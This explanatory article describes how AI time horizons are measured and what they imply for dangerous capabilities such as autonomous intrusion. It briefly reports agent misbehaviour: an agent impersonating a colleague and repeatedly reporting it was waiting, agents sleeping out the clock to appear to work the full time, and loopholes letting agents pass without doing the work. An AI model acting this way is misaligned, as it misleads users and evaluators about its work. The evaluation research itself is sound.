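# Measuring whether AI models can complete multi-day tasks, and what the answer says about danger

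## What does it mean for an AI to do days of human work?

The time horizon of an AI model is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. If a model has a 50% time horizon of five hours, evaluators expect about half of its attempts to succeed at tasks that would take a specialist five hours. The measure dates from 2025 and mostly covers software work. Many claims that AI systems can now do hours or days of human work are based on it. It describes how demanding a task is, not how long a system runs, though readers often assume the latter.

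Long tasks matter commercially because most paid work consists of them. They also matter for safety, since several of the harms people fear from AI, such as breaking into a company's network, would take a person days of connected work.

### From model to agent

A language model on its own reads and writes text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and running it in a loop so that it can take many actions towards a goal. The software around the model is the scaffold, sometimes called the harness. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. On each pass through the loop, the scaffold gives the model the task and a record of events so far, and the model writes its next action, such as a command that runs a test. The scaffold executes the command and adds the output to the record. The loop ends when the model declares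 the task finished or reaches a limit. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus its harness, so an agent's score on a test reflects both.

The limit is often a token budget, which caps how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model may read and write in one attempt. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has reported results under a limit of 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. An agent that hits the cap fails the attempt, even if it would have reached the answer with another million tokens, so a tight budget can make a model look weaker than it is.

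Evaluators measure a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person. They pay people to do the task and time them, or ask experts to estimate. The result depends on who the person is, so in this literature "a day of human work" means a day for a capable person who is new to the project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record kept by the nonprofit evaluator that devised the time-horizon measure, defines a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer with little or no knowledge of the project could finish in two hours. An engineer who had worked on the same code for years might need much less time.

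At the start of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon METR had measured. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), its 50% time horizon on software tasks was about five hours. Later models have time horizons well beyond this. METR derives these figures from a curve that relates a model's success rate to how long the tasks take humans.

A model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length can still succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. METR looked at how GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, performed on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded on every attempt at around a third of the tasks, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

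### Why count in human hours?

METR proposed the measure in March 2025 because ordinary benchmark scores had become a poor guide to how well models did real work. Models were beating experts on exam-style questions, but METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* points out that they could not reliably handle fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance. METR's explanation was that agents mostly had the knowledge for each step but struggled to string many steps together. If that is right, models should fail more often on longer tasks, and they did. The models of early 2025 succeeded at almost all tasks that took people under four minutes, but at fewer than one in ten that took more than about four hours.

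METR credits Richard Ngo and Ajeya Cotra with earlier work behind this idea. Ngo's notion of "t-AGI" rates a system by the time *t* that human experts get for the same task, and Cotra worked on forecasting AI. METR's contribution was to time people on a fixed set of tasks, run models released over several years on the same tasks, and plot the results on one scale.

AISI now applies the same approach to computer security. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of security tasks that models complete on their own. AISI acknowledges, in a passage quoted in ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and easily completes others that people find hard. It still uses human time because the measure shows trends in autonomy. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of the field, treats as unsettled the further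 assumption that hours on a tidy benchmark task correspond to hours on the messier tasks of a real job.

Developers have also begun to describe what their systems can do in terms of human working time. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported OpenAI's finding that agents working alone completed nearly half of research tasks of two to four hours. Both statements can be true, because the September one allows for human direction and gives no success rate. Without a success rate, the claim that a system "can do tasks that take days" means very little.

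### Three meanings of endurance

Talk of an AI's endurance can refer to any of three quantities:

- **Human time**: how long the task would take a skilled person.
- **Clock time**: how long the agent runs before it stops.
- **Dependent steps**: how many actions the agent takes that only make sense given the results of earlier ones.

A job with more connected steps generally takes a human employee more hours, but for AI agents the number of steps and the time taken can vary separately.

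The most visible difference is between human time and clock time. On the tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. METR observes that they can often write a piece of code in one go where a person would write, test and rewrite it, and that they need to look up less. Agents also differ from one another in speed. In ProgramBench, an agent receives a finished program and its documentation and must recreate the program from scratch, which could take a person hours or days. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) ran two agents on such tasks in *AgentTime*. Claude Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average and its programs passed 65% of the checks, while GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes and its programs passed 61%. Some of that difference in speed may come from how quickly each company's servers deliver text, which is unrelated to the task.

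In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original time-horizon work, defines the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. "Serial" labour is work that one person does in sequence. The time horizon does not measure how long an AI can work independently.

Clock time can also be long for reasons that have little to do with ability. In August 2026 OpenAI was testing a "persistent mode" for Codex that would keep the agent working until a user put it "to sleep", according to Slashdot's summary of a Wired report, *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026). An agent in this mode could run for a week without finishing a task that would take a person an afternoon.

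Counting steps can also mislead, because failure adds steps. Wang and colleagues distinguish the horizon a task requires from the horizon a run realises, since repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. In their example, an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run contained 98 actions and lasted 22 minutes, so it would count as a long performance if endurance were measured by the length of the log, even though the agent copied nothing.

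The amount of text is no better a measure of a task's length. Runs of Vending-Bench, which simulates a vending business, exceed 20 million tokens, although each decision is simple. Wang and colleagues conclude that no single count defines a long task. They call a task long when its outcome depends materially on keeping track of earlier results, respecting the dependencies between steps, or recovering from mistakes.

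### Can agents work for as long as someone asks?

*AgentTime*, published in October 2026, is the most direct test so far of whether an agent can work for a requested length of time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko collected 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, ranging from closed science questions to software engineering and automated research. They removed the benchmarks' own time limits and added one instruction to each prompt, telling the agent to work on the task "for a full" number of minutes or hours. Each agent attempted each task three times, with a different requested duration each time. The requests ranged from about a minute to 60 hours, and the longest request for a task was typically 16 times the shortest. A timer the agent could not access measured how long it worked.

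The experiment covered three agents: Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. In a separate set of runs, the same agents did the tasks without a requested duration.

| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical factor by which runs missed it | Increase in running time when the request grew 16-fold | Median running time with no request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
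| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9 | 1.9-fold | 13 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.8 | 5.0-fold | 6 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.2 | 12.1-fold | 10 minutes |

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed, regardless of how long the user had asked it to work. It ran over when asked for a short run and stopped early when asked for a long one. Its running time followed the request more closely on open-ended work, such as optimising a program, where there is always something left to improve. When the researchers ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on a subset of tasks, most of the difference between the two models remained.

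Sol ended on time roughly ten times as often as Fable, but their work scored about the same. On the sixteen benchmarks with enough graded runs for a fair comparison, Sol averaged 55.6% and Fable 54.6%. Ending on time also did not mean that an agent had kept working until then. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 49 runs in which Astra finished a multi-step task on schedule. In 11 of them, the agent was still improving its result, or running a job it needed, near the end. In 24, it was re-checking earlier work, which may have had some value. In the other 14, it appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up.

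Extra time usually didn't help. On nearly two thirds of tasks, the score was the same at the longest requested time as at the shortest, and it rose on only about a quarter. On one computer-use task, though, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

Part of the difficulty is that a language model has no internal clock. It has to infer the time from cues in its record, such as log timestamps. When the researchers asked agents how long a finished run had taken, the answers were close if the record still had these cues. Without them, Sol's typical error grew to a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's grew to about 2.6.

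*AgentTime* provides little evidence about multi-day work. Only four of its 222 tasks involved requests longer than 8.3 hours, and each agent attempted each duration only once. The study does establish that keeping to a schedule and finishing a task are separate abilities, and the time horizon measures only the ability to finish.

### What makes a task one long task

A measure based on human time needs a rule for what counts as a single task, because otherwise anyone could make a long task by combining short ones. METR requires a task to be a coherent unit of work that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems would take a person a thousand hours, but METR counts them as a one-hour task done a thousand times. It treats searching a ten-million-word text for particular facts the same way. In both cases, a thousand people or copies of a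 model could divide the work and finish quickly, and a mistake in one piece wouldn't affect the others.

METR thinks of a long task as something like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Suppose a company's nightly data import crashes. An engineer corrects a date format, and the import runs further but stops at duplicate customer records. Deleting the duplicates breaks the billing report, which relied on one of them. A second engineer could not have started on the billing fault earlier, because it did not exist, and would struggle to fix it now without knowing which records were deleted. Work of this kind is hard to speed up by adding people, and an agent that loses track of its earlier changes will keep returning to the same problems.

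The rule works well for tasks that take hours but is harder to apply to longer ones. Most projects that take people months involve colleagues, managers and changes of plan, whereas the tasks in METR's suite are self-contained. Kwa's note for METR considers an AI with a time horizon of three years. This could mean that the AI can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole project with no feedback. Kwa writes that METR had no tasks involving back-and-forth with a human, so there is no right answer as to which it means.

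## How are long tasks built and timed?

To calculate a time horizon, evaluators need a set of tasks that both people and agents can attempt, and the time each one takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which set out METR's method, gives cuda_backtesting as an example of an eight-hour task. The worker starts with a Python program that checks how trades would have turned out on past data. They have to speed it up by writing code that runs on a graphics chip, aiming for a 30-fold improvement, while preserving everything the program already does.

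### From instructions to results

People and agents work from the same written instructions for each task. METR tries to make these complete, because there is nobody to ask if something is ambiguous. They work in a prepared computing environment that contains the files and tools the task needs. Sealing this environment off from the outside world keeps a task the same from year to year, but some of METR's tasks rely on websites. According to *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, those tasks can become easier or harder after METR has timed people on them.

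A program called a scorer then checks the result. For cuda_backtesting, a scorer could run the old and new versions of the tool on the same data, confirm that the outputs match, and compare the running times. Some scorers return only a pass or a fail. When a scorer returns a number, METR chooses a threshold for that task to represent human performance. For most of these tasks, the threshold is the score that the human participants were also trying to reach.

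These parts are easy to get wrong. When METR introduced its current suite in January 2026, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed another 53, together 40% of the old suite. The usual reasons, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, were confusing instructions, errors in the scorer, or loopholes that let an agent pass without doing the work. METR revised the human time for 26 of the 53 changed tasks. Scorer errors are a particular problem because an agent that fails due to one looks the same in the results as an agent that couldn't do the task.

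Once a task has passed METR's quality checks and has a human completion time, it can go into the test set. METR first tries each new model on a small, separate group of development tasks, where staff choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model six times independently on every test task, around 1,000 runs in all, with limits on tokens and time. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task in 2025. The runs should take about a day, but an evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks because the software that runs the tasks breaks, some tasks need repair, and reviewers have to check whether an agent cheated or ran short of tokens.

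### Where the 228 tasks come from

Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks in 79 families. A family is a group of closely related tasks. An agent that can do one of them can often do the others, so METR gives each task in a large family less weight. The tasks come from the same three sources as the original suite, which had the following make-up:

| Source | Tasks in the original suite | Human time | Content |
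|---|---|---|---|
| Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps of a software developer's work |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Varied software tasks, including machine learning and cybersecurity |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Research engineering in machine learning |

The SWAA tasks are very short. One is to pick out the shell script from four files by their names, which takes a person three seconds. METR wrote these tasks to place models from before 2023 on the same scale as later ones.

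HCAST tasks cover most of the range between seconds and days. The easier ones include looking up a fact on Wikipedia, which takes a minute, and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, which takes nine minutes. In a 56-minute task, the worker gets example files in two data formats and must write a script that converts one into the other, without being told the conversion rules. Kwa and colleagues judge that tasks start to have value as standalone projects at around an hour. All 73 tasks that METR added for Time Horizon 1.1 came from HCAST, so HCAST supplies most of METR's current suite.

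RE-Bench fixes the working time at eight hours and measures how good the result is. To pass, an agent must reach the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. An eight-hour rating in RE-Bench therefore means that the passing score is what people achieve on average in about eight hours, whereas in HCAST it means that people needed about eight hours to reach a set target.

### Whom METR times

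METR gets its human times from baseliners, contractors who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended a university ranked in the world's top 100. METR generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. A typical task gets about four attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data. METR's original study used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours.

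Skilled people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the SWAA tasks, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench. METR calculates human time from the successful attempts alone, which can make a hard task look shorter than it is. For example, if a task would take competent people anywhere from five to 15 hours, and everyone who hasn't finished after ten gives up, the recorded time would reflect only the faster workers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, raises another possible bias, that stronger contractors may have attempted the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data to test it.

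METR combines the successful times with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n times together and takes the nth root. If three people take 4, 8 and 16 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 512, or 8 hours, while the ordinary average is 9.3 hours. The geometric mean suits these times because people's speeds tend to differ by ratios, with one person taking twice as long as another whether the task is short or long. One very slow attempt also raises it less than it raises the ordinary average. It also suits the curve METR uses to estimate time horizons, because that curve uses the logarithm of human time, and on a logarithmic scale the geometric mean is the ordinary average.

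These times depend heavily on how well the person knows the code. Kwa and colleagues looked at a small set of issues in METR's own software and found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code. The agents did worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted, but their results were consistent with the contractors' times. If the same ratio held for an eight-hour task, someone who knew the code well might finish it in half an hour to an hour and a half. The sample is too small to put much weight on the exact figures.

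For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable timing, for example because too few people succeeded. It then uses either an expert's estimate of how long the task would take or the time an expert needed while testing that the task worked. Estimating is much cheaper than timing, but an estimator can overlook a difficulty that a real attempt would expose.

Errors in human times can make time horizons too long or too short. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for noise in the times could lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, though this estimate is very uncertain. ErnestScribbler finds that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

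### Why tasks longer than a day are scarce

The 29% figure is an average over the whole suite, and measured times are much rarer among long tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the original suite, but METR measured human times for only five of them, and the other 26 have estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the tasks behind the original time horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less. Claims about multi-day work therefore depend on the part of the suite with the fewest tasks and the least measurement.

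The most obvious obstacle is money. According to the essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than $1 million, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. If half the attempts failed, as they did on HCAST and RE-Bench, and the failed attempts ran as long as the successful ones, getting two usable timings per task would take about 6,400 hours. Even the incomplete timings for HCAST and RE-Bench took several years of researchers' work.

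Finding people who will do the work unaided is hard even with money to pay them. *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios*, an essay from researchers at Fulcrum, reports that few programmers now work without AI assistance, so it is hard to persuade anyone to spend a long time on a software task that way. Anyone who agrees may be slower than usual because the way of working is unfamiliar. METR and the research organisation Epoch AI could not get any human timings for MirrorCode, a set of long tasks they developed together. In one of these tasks, an agent must reimplement a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which Epoch believes would take an engineer weeks.

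The Fulcrum essay proposes measuring cost instead. Evaluators would let people use agents however they liked, then add the cost of their hours to the cost of the AI usage. If an engineer who earns $100 an hour spent 20 hours and $300 of AI usage on a task, its cost would be $2,300. This method would also work for tasks done by several people, and it would value an expert's hour more than a beginner's. But AI labour of a given quality keeps getting cheaper, so the same task would cost less each year without becoming any easier. The essay suggests keeping separate, dated suites to deal with this. I think most readers would also find a cost in dollars harder to interpret than a number of days.

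Longer work is also less likely to be a single task. Cotra observes that a simple browser game, which might take eight hours to build, has separate parts, but decisions about one part keep affecting the others. In a month-long project to build an online shop, one person can build the checkout page while another builds the inventory panel, and a written plan may help both. Many month-long projects would therefore fail METR's requirement that a task be a coherent unit, because they are closer to bundles of shorter tasks. Cotra mentions a METR colleague's proposal to rate tasks by the calendar time a large team would need, which would give a low rating to work that divides easily.

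Automatic scoring further narrows the choice of tasks. A program can check whether a tool runs 30 times as fast, but it can't easily check whether a month of research addressed a worthwhile question. Evaluators who need automatic scoring will tend to pick long tasks with checkable results, and the Fulcrum essay argues that time horizons based on such tasks will be too high for work in general. Reimplementing an existing program, as in MirrorCode, has a clear target even when the work would take weeks. However, models partly saturated MirrorCode while its developers were still building it.

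### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It evaluates public models on abilities that could speed up AI research and development. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The lengths of the added tasks are estimates, so the extended scale still depends on expert judgement.

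METR also added open-ended tasks that call for judgement. In one, a model designs a new evaluation for AI systems, and METR's researchers score the design on whether it would be useful to them. Their verdicts include "clearly below the bar" and "borderline above the bar". In another task, models score philosophical arguments, and METR compares their performance with people's.

These tasks don't need an automatic scorer, but judging them by hand has drawbacks. METR's staff design evaluations for a living and should be good judges of them, but they can't read thousands of designs, and another organisation's experts might set a different bar. A verdict of "borderline above the bar" also can't be converted into hours. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor nevertheless welcomed the move towards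 more creative evaluations.

### Timing security experts

AISI has the same shortage of long tasks in computer security. Each task in its main suite asks an agent to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained target system. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks, a much smaller share than METR timed in its own suite, and relies on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. The longest takes 12 hours, or a day and a half of ordinary work.

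AISI accepts that different experts might have been faster or slower than the ones it timed, but considers human timings more objective than the alternatives. It also runs cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where an agent must carry out a long series of connected steps. These are closer to sustained work than the tasks in the main suite. But AISI had only two ranges when it published its time horizons, and it left them out of the calculation.

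### Lengthening a task one step at a time

HORIZON, a benchmark from April 2026, measures a task's length in actions instead of human time. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines this length, called the "intrinsic horizon" or H*, as the smallest number of effective actions an ideal agent would need. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a website has an H* of 8, from the search to the checkout.

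The researchers begin with a short task and lengthen it in one of two ways. Depth extension inserts extra steps that even an ideal agent could not skip:

H*(s) = H*(base) + Δ(s)

Here *s* is the level of extension and Δ(s) is the number of added actions, which grows with each level. A level typically adds one or two permission checks to operating-system tasks and may add two or three filtering operations to database tasks.

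Breadth extension joins several independent tasks into one:

H*(s) = H*₁ + H*₂ + … + H*ₛ + ε(s)

The last term, ε(s), counts the extra actions needed to manage the tasks together. For example, a simulated robot that stacks cubes and then arranges spheres may have to check that it hasn't knocked the cubes over. HORIZON uses this method for web tasks and simulated robots, where the starting conditions vary.

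METR would probably count many of the breadth-extended tasks as several short tasks, since only the need to coordinate the parts connects them. Depth extension produces tasks closer to METR's idea of a long task, because the added steps belong to a single job. It also helps researchers better isolate the effect of length, because with HORIZON they can compare an agent's results on the same task before and after adding steps. METR's eight-hour tasks differ from its ten-minute tasks in subject and required knowledge as well as length, so an agent may fail the longer ones for reasons other than length.

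The method's weakness is that H* has no fixed relation to human time. A person might need only a few seconds for an added permission check but an hour of thought before a single action in a research project. A task with 50 necessary actions could therefore take a few minutes or an afternoon, so HORIZON is better for studying how agents fail as tasks require more actions than for estimating how many days of human work they can replace.

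## How is a time horizon calculated, and how precise is it?

METR calculates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its test results and finding the task length at which the curve crosses a 50% success rate. The result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. Cotra gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, and several defensible changes to the calculation lower the estimate to between five and nine hours. Comparisons between models are more reliable than any single figure, because many errors shift every model's result in the same direction.

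### The success curve

The method is logistic regression, a standard way to relate a yes-or-no outcome to a quantity. Kwa and colleagues write a model's probability of completing a task as

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, and METR estimates *h* and *β* separately for each model. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and the probability of success is σ(0), or one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope, *β*, sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

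With natural logarithms, the formula simplifies to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

To find the 80% horizon, set *p* to 0.8. Then (t/h)^β must equal 1/0.8 − 1, which is 1/4, and solving for *t* gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours, since (1/4)^(1/0.6) is about 0.1. The formula gives it a success rate of about 70% on three-hour tasks and 30% on 48-hour tasks. Opus 4.6 is similar. In March 2026, METR put its 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at roughly an hour and ten minutes, so this "12-hour" model fails about one time in five on tasks that take a person little more than an hour.

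A tenfold gap between the two horizons is wider than usual. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons for the models they tested. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length for those results, or about 0.87 with natural logarithms. That slope makes the 80% horizon about a fifth of the 50% one. Opus 4.6's curve is flatter, partly because of how METR fits it.

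The two horizons also depend on each other, because METR estimates only two numbers per model, so the top and bottom of the curve cannot move separately. If a new model passes more 20-hour tasks than its predecessor and does equally well on short ones, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter, which implies more failures on short tasks. The 80% horizon can then fall even though the model got no worse at anything. Kwa acknowledges this in METR's January 2026 note on the measure's limitations. He would prefer a flexible curve whose only constraint is that success never rises with task length. METR kept the simpler curve partly because the 80% figure began as a check on the main result, and partly so that readers could follow the method.

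The formula can produce a horizon for any success rate, but at high or low rates METR has too few tasks of the relevant length to support the result. For the 12-hour model above, the 20% horizon would be 121 hours, or three working weeks, but METR's suite has no task longer than 30 hours. The 99% horizon would be about 20 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

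### Fitting the curve

METR chooses the values of *h* and *β* that make a model's actual passes and failures as probable as possible. Its software does this by maximising a sum over all the tasks:

Σ w × (S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p))

*S* is the share of a model's attempts at the task that succeeded, *p* is the probability from the curve, and *w* is the task's weight.

The weight reduces the influence of large task families. A family can contain from one to 20 tasks, and each task's weight is one divided by the square root of that number. In a family of 16, every task has a weight of 1/4, so the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks. This is a compromise between counting the family as 16 tasks, which would overstate how much METR learns from it, and counting it as one, which would ignore real differences between the tasks. METR found that removing the weights changes time horizons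 by less than 10%.

### What does 50% mean across tasks?

GPT-5's results on tasks near its time horizon were much more consistent than coin tosses would be. It passed about a third of the tasks on every attempt and failed another third on every attempt. If each attempt were an independent coin toss, six attempts at the same task would all come out the same way only about 3% of the time.

Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern in METR's data for 26 AI models. In 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a given task either all succeeded or all failed. If attempts were independent and METR's type of curve were correct, the figure would still be about 60%, mostly because many tasks are very easy or very hard for a given model.

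This distinction matters when an agent can retry a task. If attempts were independent, a model with a 50% success rate would succeed at least once in six tries 98% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, it would succeed at least once on only about two thirds of the tasks. Retries are also of limited use to evaluators, because a sixth failure on the same task adds little information to the first five. To measure a horizon more precisely, METR mainly needs more tasks rather than more attempts at the existing ones.

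### The confidence interval

METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap, which uses the existing data to estimate how much the result would change with a different sample of tasks. A program draws task families at random from the suite, returning each one before the next draw, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each family in the same way, and attempts within each task. METR fits the curve to the resampled data and records the time horizon. Kwa and colleagues repeated this process 10,000 times. The 95% interval is the range that remains after removing the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results.

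The resulting intervals are wide. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In METR's January 2026 note on limitations, Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. In the past, intervals had extended about a factor of two in each direction, but they were wider for the newest models.

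Too few tasks lie near the horizons of leading models. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) pointed out that the original suite had only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 had their horizons. METR (2026) added long tasks, which cut the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But Opus 4.6 arrived within weeks, and its upper limit of 66 hours was more than five times its estimate.

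The upper limit is the least precise because the curve falls only where the model fails tasks. Opus 4.6 passed many of the longest tasks, so some reshuffled suites contain few long tasks that it failed. The curves for those suites don't fall to 50% until task lengths far longer than any METR tested. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

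The bootstrap accounts only for errors from the choice of tasks and from chance in individual attempts. It does not account for errors in the assumed shape of the curve or in the human times.

### How much does the method change the answer?

In March 2026, METR analysed the assumptions that the bootstrap leaves out, after a mistake was found in its software. Until 3 March, the software had penalised steep slopes. Statisticians often use such penalties, called regularisation, to keep a fit from following sparse data too closely, but this one made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the mistake had inflated the best models' time horizons. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less.

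METR then recalculated the horizons in several other ways. Opus 4.6's horizon changed the most because it was closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

| Calculation | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | about 9 h |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
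| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, which is better than it really did, yet its 50% time horizon fell by three hours. This happened because the fit penalizes unexpected failures heavily. If the curve gives a model a 99.9% chance of passing an easy task, the penalty for a failure is about ten times as large as on a task where the chance was 50%. Models do occasionally fail easy tasks, and the fit reduces the total penalty by flattening the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. With the easy failures removed, the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 almost doubled, to over two hours.

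METR tried curves that avoid this problem, including one that caps reliability at 99.5% and others that allow more failures on short tasks. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. To see which curves predict best, METR left out one task family at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and compared its predictions with the results on the omitted family. A single slope shared by all models predicted best, apparently because estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information. This result is the strongest argument in the analysis for a figure nearer eight hours than twelve, since it rests on predictive accuracy.

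#### Public tasks

About 15% of METR's tasks are publicly available, including all five RE-Bench tasks in the current suite, so a developer could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. For most models, excluding the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by 5% to 10%. For Opus 4.6, it lowers the horizon by 40%, mainly because of four RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.5 succeeded in between 0% and 50% of its attempts at each of those four, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86%.

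Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also did unusually well on other tasks that, like those in RE-Bench, involve optimising a program or a model. METR suspects that the improvement was real, and that the drop mostly shows how far a handful of tasks can move a time horizon. I see no reason to doubt that explanation, but it suggests that the result is imprecise.

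#### Noise in human times

METR also compared repeated human attempts at the same tasks, and estimates that 80% of attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's "true" length. Expert estimates are less accurate, with 80% falling within a factor of four. A task that an expert puts at 16 hours could therefore be a four-hour task.

The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times came out too high, just as the top scorers in an exam tend to have had some luck. These errors therefore do not simply average out, and a model that passes such a task gets credit for more hours than the work requires.

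METR could not remove the noise in the human times, so it added more by multiplying them by random factors, creating 200 altered data sets at each noise level. It measured how much the time horizons rose, then extended that trend backwards to estimate the horizons with no noise. This projection is imprecise. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contain, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 rose by anywhere from 0% to 150%. For leading models in general, METR cannot rule out either no correction or a 60% reduction.

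In a cruder check, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This had a smaller effect, lowering recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours. Gross overestimates of the length of a few long tasks therefore cannot be the main reason the horizons are high.

Most of METR's alternatives lower the estimate, but the analysis left out ErnestScribbler's correction for failed human attempts, which raises it by 28% to 47%. If this correction could simply be multiplied with the one for noise, the two would nearly cancel for Opus 4.6, giving roughly 10 to 11 hours. The corrections may overlap, so this result is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the many downward adjustments are weaker evidence of an inflated figure than they first appear.

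### Are equal steps equally hard?

METR's formula assumes that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. On that assumption, going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to five hours, because both multiply the length by ten. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the formula's straight line with a flexible curve:

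log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log t)

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. Each model has its own ability, α, while the slope β and the function *f* are the same for all models. The function converts human time into difficulty for AI, and it can take almost any shape as long as difficulty never falls when human time rises. In METR's formula, *f* would be a straight line.

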